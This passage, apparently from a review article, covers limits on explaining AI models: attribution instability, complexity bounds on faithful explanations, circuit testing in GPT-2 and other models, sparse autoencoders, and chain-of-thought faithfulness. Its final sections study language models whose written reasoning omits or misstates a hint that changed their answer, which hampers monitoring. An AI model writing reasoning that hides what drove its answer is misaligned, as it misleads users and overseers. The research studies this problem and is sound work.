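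The theorem concerns a single ranking that must apply to many models, so it does not rule out a good explanation of one fixed model. For lender A, the order salary, bank history, guarantor is faithful and complete, and an exact method will produce it every time. Auditors who examine the model the bank actually uses can all reach the same correct answer about which of two interchangeable features it relies on. Caraker and colleagues describe such an audit as a coin flip, but the randomness comes from training the model.

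Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using its own attributions, with a warning about instability. They also apply their argument to choosing between two equally good models. Which model scores higher will depend on the test sample, so no fixed ranking can match the results on every sample.

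### How long is a complete explanation?

A single fixed model can be hard to explain for another reason, which is that it may have no short description. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold:

- the task is complex
- the model performs well
- people can understand the explanation
- the explanation is completely faithful

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Printing a patternless string of the same length takes a program about as long as the string. The complexity of a task is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output.

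Suzuki and Wang measure performance by the surprisal of the right output, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 1/8 means 3 bits. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Understanding is difficult to define, so they use a necessary condition, that the explanation must be short enough to read.

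For any input and its right output, they prove that

surprise + length of the explanation in bits + a small logarithmic term ≥ complexity of the right output + a constant.

The constant is the same for every model, input and output. The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file:

1. From the explanation, a program can calculate the probability of every output.
2. With these probabilities, it can build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for the right output is only a few bits longer than the model's surprise.
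3. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct the right output. The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends.
4. Together they therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that output.

Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, which is about 1,100 characters of plain text, or half a page. The inequality therefore makes explanations unreadably long only when complexity is very much larger than surprise.

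High complexity alone does not create such a gap. Compare two tasks:

| Right output | Complexity | Surprise of the best model | Shortest complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new coin flips each time | About 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | One sentence |
| The same patternless string of 10,000 bits each time | About 10,000 bits | 0 | About 10,000 bits |

The best model of the coin flips has a short description because it gives every sequence the same probability. The best model of the fixed string has to contain the string, and so does any complete explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang use such a string to prove that the inequality can require a long explanation even when the task involves no randomness.

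Whether writing or drawing resembles the fixed string closely enough is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of such tasks in practice. Their evidence is that programs wrote poorly until large language models. Good writing plausibly requires an enormous amount of stored detail, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but they aren't readable. A small language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading without ever stopping could read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading all the weights would take about 14 years. At the other extreme, the formula max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3 completely explains the OR lender in under twenty characters. The four conditions don't conflict for such a simple model because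 the first one doesn't hold.

### Would approximate faithfulness help?

Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, but their inequality already covers some of them. An explanation that provides its own probabilities, somewhat different from the model's, is a completely faithful explanation of a different model, so the inequality applies to that model. If the explanation assigns the right output a surprise at most t bits higher than the original model does, the minimum length falls by at most t bits. In the example above, an explanation that understates the probability of the right output by a factor of about 1,000 has a t of about 10, so the minimum length falls only from 8,000 bits to about 7,990.

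Another definition of "approximate" makes the problem trivial. Suppose each probability may be wrong by up to 0.01. A long reply can have so many possible wordings that none has a probability above 0.01, so the statement "every reply has a probability of 0" would satisfy this definition but be uninformative.

A more useful approach is to explain less of the output. Whether a chatbot will refuse a request can be recorded in a single bit, so the inequality places no meaningful limit on how short an explanation of refusals can be. This fits Suzuki and Wang's own advice to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Alternatively, one can use a simpler model and accept worse performance.

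Suzuki and Wang also conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. That is reasonable for large models if faithfulness means reproducing every probability, but most tests of faithfulness are much less strict. For example, even a model with billions of weights can have a rationale with a sufficiency gap of 0 for one input, if the features in the rationale are enough on their own to produce the same score.

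According to Caraker and colleagues, Rao (2025) also derives limits from Kolmogorov complexity but does not consider retraining stability. Suzuki and Wang do not consider it either, and their theorem would hold even if training always produced the same model.

### Models whose output jumps

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proves a conflict between faithfulness and robustness for a single model. It introduces the Explanation Reliability Index, defined as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance. The disturbances include input noise, duplicated features, retraining and gradual changes in the data.

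In one test, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, while gradient×input scored only 0.21. Yet a simple model built from the features that gradient×input ranked highest explained 87% of the variation in the target, and the constant explanation was useless for choosing features.

To exclude useless explanations from their theorem, Sengupta and colleagues add a condition called local faithfulness. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, there must be some positive number c such that, for every x′ near x,

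distance between E(x) and E(x′) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|.

In words, the explanation has to change at least in proportion to the output. Now suppose a lender's output is 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 euros and 0 for lower ones, and c is 0.5. The conflict follows in three steps:

1. Compare an applicant who earns exactly 30,000 euros with applicants who earn one euro less, one cent less, and so on. The output differs by 1 each time.
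2. By local faithfulness, their explanations must differ by at least 0.5 each time.
3. Stability requires the difference between explanations to shrink to 0 as the incomes get closer. It can't do both.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest making the model smoother, measuring stability only away from the jumps, or averaging over small changes to the input. The theorem doesn't apply to models without jumps. Decision trees have jumps, but most neural networks produce scores that change continuously, even if the highest-scoring class changes suddenly. Explanations of a model without jumps can still be unstable. With fractional inputs, for example, the OR lender's gradient changes abruptly even though its score doesn't.

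The condition itself is a questionable definition of faithfulness:

| Explanation | Accurate? | Locally faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (3, 1) for f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ | Yes | No |
| "The lender approves incomes of at least 30,000 euros" | Yes | No |
| All credit for the output goes to the applicant's favourite colour, which the model ignores | No | Yes |

The weights and the rule describe their models exactly but fail because they stay the same when the output changes. The favourite colour passes because its attribution rises and falls with the output. The theorem rules out an explanation that both tracks a jumping output and changes smoothly. A short, accurate rule can describe the jump without changing.

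Sengupta and colleagues also prove a result about duplicated features. If an explanation gives 0.8 to one copy and 0.2 to the other, replacing both values with a single number between them must change at least one by 0.3 or more. The best choice is 0.5, which changes each by exactly 0.3. Sum completeness would rule out 0.5, because a merged feature that replaces both copies should receive their total, 1. The right way to treat duplicates therefore depends on whether the explanation must satisfy sum completeness.

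### Do the proofs amount to a general impossibility?

The three proofs use the same words for different requirements:

| | Caraker and colleagues | Suzuki and Wang | Sengupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the explanation | Many models trained on similar data | One model's output probabilities | One model near one input |
| Faithful | The ranking follows each model's attributions | A program can recover every probability | The explanation changes at least in proportion to the output |
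| Stable | The same ranking for every model | Not required | Nearly the same explanation for nearly the same input |
| Complete | No ties | Part of "completely faithful": nothing about the output is missing | Not required |
| Source of the conflict | Interchangeable features | Right outputs with no short description | A jump in the output |

A model can face one of these conflicts without the others, so the three columns together don't prove that faithfulness, stability and completeness are incompatible in general. One short formula explains lender A completely, and its score doesn't jump, but retraining might replace it with lender B. The lender with the income threshold also has a short rule, and retraining should recover it if income is the only feature that matters. Its only problem is that an attribution can't follow the jump smoothly. A large language model may be too complex for a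 readable complete explanation, even if its developers never retrain it.

Older impossibility results also need careful reading. Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. The "completeness" in Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem is unrelated to ties in a ranking.

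## Do the same conflicts arise when explaining a model's internal parts?

Attributions and rationales explain a model's output in terms of its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead explain a behaviour in terms of the parts of the network that produce it. Their explanation is often a circuit, a set of components they believe is responsible for one behaviour. The components can be whole layers, single neurons or, in many studies, attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

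Researchers test a circuit by ablation, running the model but replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the case at hand. Attribution tests similarly replace input features with a baseline. If the behaviour persists when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit is enough to produce it.

### Three requirements for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance as the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, a difference that averaged 3.56. They proposed a circuit of 26 heads and three criteria for judging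 it.

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average score when everything outside C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit without the components in K.

- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small
- completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components
- minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other components such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score a lot

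Completeness therefore requires the circuit to keep matching the model when both lose the same parts. More recent work often uses two ratios, where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated:

- faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)); 1 is perfect
- completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)); 0 is perfect

The completeness ratio is the share of the behaviour that the model can still produce without the circuit, so despite its name, a lower ratio is better.

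The toy lenders can serve as networks if we treat their three inputs as components that either work (1) or don't (0):

| Circuit | Faithfulness, OR model | Completeness, OR model | Faithfulness, AND model | Completeness, AND model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR model, {1, 3} produces the whole output, and dropping either component lowers it, so the circuit is faithful and minimal. But component 2 alone yields 1 of the 1.5 points, so the circuit is incomplete. In the AND model, {1, 3} produces only a third of the output, yet the model produces nothing without those two components. The two ratios restate the sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness. In these models, each ratio equals 1 − m/1.5, where m is the corresponding older measure.

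Adding component 2 makes the OR circuit complete, but whether the larger circuit is minimal depends on the definition. If a tester removes only one component at a time, removing either component 1 or component 2 changes nothing, so both look superfluous. By that test, no circuit for the OR model is faithful, complete and minimal. Wang and colleagues allow the tester to remove component 2 first. Removing component 1 then lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, so {1, 2, 3} counts as minimal. They illustrate their criteria with a similar case, a model that runs two identical circuits and combines the results with OR.

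### Backup components

GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. Three of its heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

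The 26-head circuit scores 0.46 below the full model, reproducing 87% of its score. A smaller circuit, which leaves out the backup heads and two heads that make the right answer less likely, differs from the full model by only 0.1. Anyone choosing by faithfulness and size would pick the smaller circuit and miss the backup heads.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness on only a sample of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between circuit and model for the larger circuit, and clear gaps for the smaller one. But when a program built the set K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, or 87% of the model's full score. The smaller circuit did about equally badly. A circuit may therefore pass a completeness test only because the search was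 too weak to find the large gaps.

The ratio formula is easier to satisfy than the subset test because it removes the whole circuit at once. In the model max(x1, x2)·x3, component 3 is essential, and components 1 and 2 can replace each other. The circuit {1, 3} produces the full output of 1, and removing it leaves only component 2, which produces 0. The circuit therefore has perfect ratios, 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, even though it omits a full substitute for component 1. The subset test detects this omission. When component 1 is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit produces 0 but the model still produces 1. GPT-2's backup heads may be in the same position as component 2, since they perform the same function as the name movers and probably depend on the same earlier heads.

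Backups also affect how researchers find a circuit in the first place. They can ablate parts of an intact model to see what it needs, or restore parts of a fully ablated model to see what is enough. For single components, the two methods give:

| Component | Fall when ablated, OR model | Rise when restored, OR model | Fall when ablated, AND model | Rise when restored, AND model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
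| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablating one component at a time misses components 1 and 2 in the OR model, and restoring one at a time misses them in the AND model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines both methods and sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", which behave like component 3. It finds that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths.

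### What replaces an ablated component?

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. They had found that zeros gave noisy results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other choices, and its score of 87% turned out to depend heavily on the method:

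| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use the output from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

Some combinations put the score above 100%, meaning the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. Others put it below 0%, meaning the circuit favors the wrong name. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different combinations.

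The last change in the table affects only the order of the calculation. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if the preferences are averaged first. If a percentage is calculated for each sentence first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither score shows that the circuit differs from the model on both sentences. On the GPT-2 circuit, Miller and colleagues found large differences between sentences even with the same method, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

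The choice of replacement value can reflect what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a small network whose workings are known exactly, because a program was compiled into its weights. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only a signal for the position, and this signal is the same for every text. Replacing the signal with the one from another text therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information and makes the connection seem essential.

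Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero version as the correct answer, and all three appeared to fail. But the algorithms used or approximated replacement from another text. When Miller and colleagues used a correct answer based on the same kind of replacement, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three found it perfectly.

Researchers studying GPT-2 face the same choice between zeros and averages, and as with attributions, the right test depends on which claim they want to check. Zeros are suitable if they want the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next. If they take that for granted and ask only how the model picks the name, averages are more suitable.

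### Many circuits for one behaviour

In the OR model, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both faithful and minimal, so a search can return either one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model was given a series of unrelated words that ended by repeating its opening, and had to supply the word that followed the opening the first time.

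The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data and added a mixed control, making five conditions. They drew three separate sets of sentences for each condition. For each set and each of five models, an algorithm deleted every connection whose ablation barely changed the output, leaving 75 circuits in total.

The circuits passed the usual checks. Each beat 100 random circuits with the same number of connections, and a model with its circuit removed got at most 0.44% of the answers right. Yet in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band. The circuits were still interchangeable, since across the five models they kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy when tested on sentences from another draw.

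Outperforming random circuits is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the only explanation, or the right one. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Similarly, component 3, the only one shared by {1, 3} and {2, 3}, produces a third of the OR model's output. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more in the four larger models, so combining several searches is a practical remedy.

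The near-zero accuracy without the circuit does not prove completeness, because in the four larger models, 52% to 79% of the connections were missing from at least one other circuit that worked equally well. Accuracy probably falls anyway because the circuits share parts that every route depends on, like component 3 in max(x1, x2)·x3, so removing one circuit also disables its substitutes.

The circuits for rare and common words also differed slightly more from each other than circuits for the same band did, which might suggest that the models process rare words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the connections found for only one band to the shared core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, so the connections were hardly specialised. When they trained small networks to follow two different rules, their method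 did detect a difference. They conclude that different circuits are not enough to show different mechanisms, though their test could have missed very small effects or differences within a component.

They also warn that scores depend on whether the test keeps whole components or only specific connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search deleted. In the largest model, this raised the common core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-2, where restricting the test to the circuit's own connections raised the score. The two studies use different measures, accuracy and strength of preference, but together they show that testing only the circuit's own connections does not always lower the score.

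### Neurons or learned features?

The size of a circuit depends on what counts as one part. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first translate a network's activity into features that they hope are easier to label. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to describe a list of activations x with a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and to rebuild x from those features. A common version minimises

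‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, no feature is negative, and λ is the weight on sparsity. The sum in this formula is an L1 penalty. Unlike sum-complete attributions, features have no fixed total, so the penalty can push many of them to zero. Researchers usually report the average number of active features and the reconstruction error. A larger λ lowers the first and raises the second.

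The reconstruction error can look small or large depending on the scale. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers still reported good scores, partly because they compared this damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero.

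Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2. Replacing some of its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raises the loss to 2.3, and replacing them with zeros raises it to 12. The autoencoder "recovers" (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2), or 97%, of the loss. If the comparison is instead with an ablation that raises the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder recovers 85%.

Even a sparse and accurate reconstruction may consist of the wrong features. Suppose a network represents "US city" and "New York" as two separate directions of equal length, and a fifth of the cities in a text are New York. Two autoencoders could describe them like this:

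| City in the text | Active features, autoencoder A | Active features, autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| New York | "US city" and "New York" | "New York, a US city" |
| Any other | "US city" | "US city except New York" |
| Average number active | 1.2 | 1 |

A and B both rebuild the activations exactly. Training favours B because it is sparser, and B would also have the lower L1 penalty. But A matches the network's own concepts, and anyone who uses B's second feature to detect US cities will miss every mention of New York. Researchers call this problem feature absorption.

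A related problem is feature splitting, in which one concept becomes many narrow features. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. As the researchers added more features, the features also became less general. The sparsest description that reconstructs the model's activity therefore does not reliably match the model's concepts.

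Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ask whether the translation is needed. They looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are", in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, replaced all but the highest-ranked with their average values, and scored the result on 40 further pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness ratios, so these circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

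Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier comparisons that favoured autoencoders to two choices of method. Researchers had measured the neurons' signals after the layer mixed them together, which requires circuits about a hundred times larger. They had also ranked components with integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues use RelP, a method that keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. They call this property completeness too, so their paper uses the word both for a form of sum completeness and for the score of a model without its circuit.

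Neurons also avoid reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. But a small circuit is easy to understand only if its parts are. Arora and colleagues studied a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps and could change the model's answer by altering them. But Anthropic's researchers had found in 2025 that learned features were easier to interpret than strongly active neurons.

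### How much of an attribution graph is error?

Those features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Anthropic's researchers use them to draw attribution graphs, which trace one answer by a language model back to the words of the prompt. The nodes between the words and the answer are active features, and each edge shows how strongly one node affects another. Whatever the features fail to reconstruct appears as an error node. Nothing leads into an error node, so the explanation stops there. Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors:

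- completeness score = the share of a node's input that comes from features or words instead of errors, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for those that influence the answer more
- replacement score = the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt

The completeness score gives partial credit for every step that is mostly explained, while the replacement score rewards only unbroken paths. In a simple chain, the replacement score is therefore the product of the explained shares at each step, and the two scores can rank graphs in opposite orders:

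| Chain | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, each with 20% error | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 steps, each with 10% error | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Real graphs show a similar effect. Anthropic's researchers compared cross-layer transcoders, whose features can act on all later layers, with simpler ones that each cover a single layer. On one prompt, the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for the simpler ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from word to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with the simpler ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the longer paths could account for most of the difference in replacement scores, although the scores and path lengths come from different prompts.

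Graphs are still hard to read at full size, so the researchers prune them and count the deleted nodes as errors. For one prompt, this is what each level of pruning cost:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graph describes the transcoders' imitation of the model, so neither score shows whether the model itself works that way. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the simpler transcoders showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph merged this chain into a single step. This makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but if the chain exists in the model, the graph misdescribes it. To check how well the imitation matches the model, the researchers altered features in both and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one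 layer later, but they diverged more in later layers.

The graphs also take as given which tokens the attention heads attend to. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended with "B", which was 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. This omission creates no error node, so it doesn't lower either score.

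### Less emphasis on complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team has since stopped treating complete accounts of this kind as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, that the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now prefers research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding its cause.

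According to Lindsey, complete accounts have proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

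Both decisions reflect priorities and don't show that complete accounts are impossible. A monitor can be useful without a complete account, as long as it seldom misses misbehaviour or raises false alarms. But an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling the components behind it needs a complete circuit, because backup components may take over, as they did when Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's name movers.

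## Is a written chain of reasoning unfaithful when it leaves something out?

A language model can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences by first writing out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, which becomes part of its input when it produces the answer. People read the steps to check how the model reached its answer or to catch misbehaviour, but the steps are not guaranteed to describe what determined the answer.

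Suppose a bank tells a model that an applicant has a steady salary and one missed payment, and asks whether to approve the loan. The model answers yes. The bank then adds a sentence to the prompt, "The branch manager thinks the answer is no", and the model writes:

> The applicant missed a payment. People who miss payments are more likely to default. So the answer is no.

The manager's opinion changed the answer, but the text doesn't mention it.

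### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions in 2023. In its usual form, the tester

1. asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer
2. adds a hint that points to a different answer and asks again
3. keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer
4. counts a text as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful otherwise.

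In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found pass rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A list of search patterns found acknowledgement in 74.4% of the texts, and the same patterns followed by a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%. The gap between the panel method and Sonnet was widest for hints that present an answer as somebody's opinion, at 97.3% against 53.9%. Most of the disputed texts mentioned the opinion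 but, in Sonnet's judgement, didn't treat it as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's.

The location of the acknowledgement also matters. Many models write their reasoning in a separate section that users may never open. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of these sections but in 28.6% of the answers.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

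Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be accurate in what it includes. They accept that the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, but not that it measures faithfulness.

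They ran it on three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B), using school science questions from OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy and yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps to answer. The hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares that marked the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. About 80% or more of the texts failed in every setting, and nearly all failed when the hint was in the metadata or marked by squares.

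Zaman and Srivastava then ran other tests on the failed texts. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots and counted it as passing if the model's answer changed. With the professor hint, 531 of Gemma's 1,181 failed texts on ARC-Easy passed this test, but none of its 83 on StrategyQA did. In a second test, they trained the model to forget one step of the text and checked whether its answer changed. Between 57% and 97% of the eligible failed texts from Llama 3.2 3B passed, depending on the questions and the hint.

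They also split the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into two parts. In the loan example, these would be:

- direct effect = the change when the bank adds the manager's opinion but keeps the text written without it
- indirect effect = the change when the bank leaves the opinion out but substitutes the text written with it

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the texts, even though they did not mention the hint.

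A written chain of reasoning can carry a hint's influence through to the answer and still mislead the reader. In one example, a model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete and chose "closed". With metadata that suggested "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and chose "open". A reader who believed the second explanation would be wrong about electricity and wouldn't learn why the model made the mistake.

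### Sampling until a text mentions the hint

If omissions come from compression, Zaman and Srivastava argue, some of the model's other attempts at the same question should include the hint. They measure this with faithful@k. For each question, n is the number of sampled texts that end in the hinted answer, and c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint. Then

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

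where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. This is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen texts acknowledges the hint. They drew 128 texts per question, tried values of k up to 32, and dropped questions on which fewer than 32 texts gave the hinted answer.

With the professor hint, Gemma's rate rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the rates for the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and squares hints, the average rates hardly rose. In a shorter version of the test on two larger models, the rate for Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 0.8 by k = 32 with the professor hint, and the rate for Qwen 3 32B rose with all three kinds of hint.

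Zaman and Srivastava's inference from the steady rise to incompleteness isn't secure, because faithful@k by definition can't fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some texts acknowledge the hint and others don't. The difference between hints is also not secure evidence that they aren't just picking out lucky samples, since each text could also be more likely to acknowledge one hint than another. When Gemma wrote a single text per question on ARC-Easy, it acknowledged the professor in 17% of the switched cases and the metadata in 0.4%. If each text independently had those chances, 16 texts would include at least one acknowledgement 95% of the time for the professor and 7% of the time for the metadata.

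Errors by the language model that judged the texts could also inflate the results. On 100 texts that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted about 11% of those that did not acknowledge the hint. At that rate, it would wrongly accept at least one of 16 such texts more than 80% of the time. The curves for the metadata and the squares are flat, so such errors must be rarer there, but errors may account for part of the rise with the professor hint.

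Faithful@k also does not test compression directly, because it adds texts without making any of them longer. Zaman and Srivastava considered allowing longer texts but rejected the idea because models may stop early anyway.

### Disclosure in the text the user reads

Suppose the bank runs its prompt 128 times, 40 of the texts refuse the loan, and four of those mention the manager. Then faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. The second number shows that the model can disclose the manager's influence. But an applicant receives only one text, and nine out of ten refusals don't mention the manager. The applicant can't make up for this by requesting more samples, because they don't know to look for a manager's opinion. The same is true of someone who monitors a model for misbehaviour and has only the text that accompanied a particular action.

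Compression is also a weak excuse for this omission. The opinion reversed the answer, and mentioning it would take one short sentence.

A written chain of reasoning can leave something out and still be true, but it misleads when the omission makes the remaining reasons look sufficient. For example, "The missed payment counted against the applicant" would be incomplete but true. The model's actual text presents the missed payment as enough for a refusal, which is false of this model, because it approves the same applicant with the same missed payment when the manager's opinion is absent.

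The objection still applies to a general demand for completeness. Every word of a prompt may influence the answer slightly, and testers focus on the hint because they put it there. Anyone who requires disclosure needs a way to decide which influences count. Shanklin and colleagues argue that institutional rules about what an explanation must disclose, and the purposes of the disclosure, can justify such choices. An influence that reverses a decision about someone is a strong candidate for disclosure under most purposes.

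A requirement that each text disclose the hint should also apply only where the hint influenced the answer, and one switched answer doesn't prove that it did. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected maths problems that a model first got wrong, then got right when a user suggested the correct answer, without mentioning the suggestion. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems, so the hint may not have influenced some of the earlier answers. Repeating the question without the hint shows how often the model would have given the same answer anyway.

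### Does the information pass through the text?

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that needs no hint. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In a faithful case, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer reaches it through the text, by the path P → C → A. In an unfaithful case, some of it takes a shortcut from P to A. This gives three requirements, the first of which resembles sufficiency for input features:

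| Property | Requirement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low: the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty of a second language model that sees only the text |
| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is near 0: the prompt adds little once the text is known | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the prompt; lower is better |
| Necessity | Changing the text changes the answer | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the text; higher is better |

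The loan text can meet all three requirements. It ends with "the answer is no", so it leaves no uncertainty about the answer. That also makes it complete, because

I(P; A given C) = H(A given C) − H(A given P and C) ≤ H(A given C) = 0.

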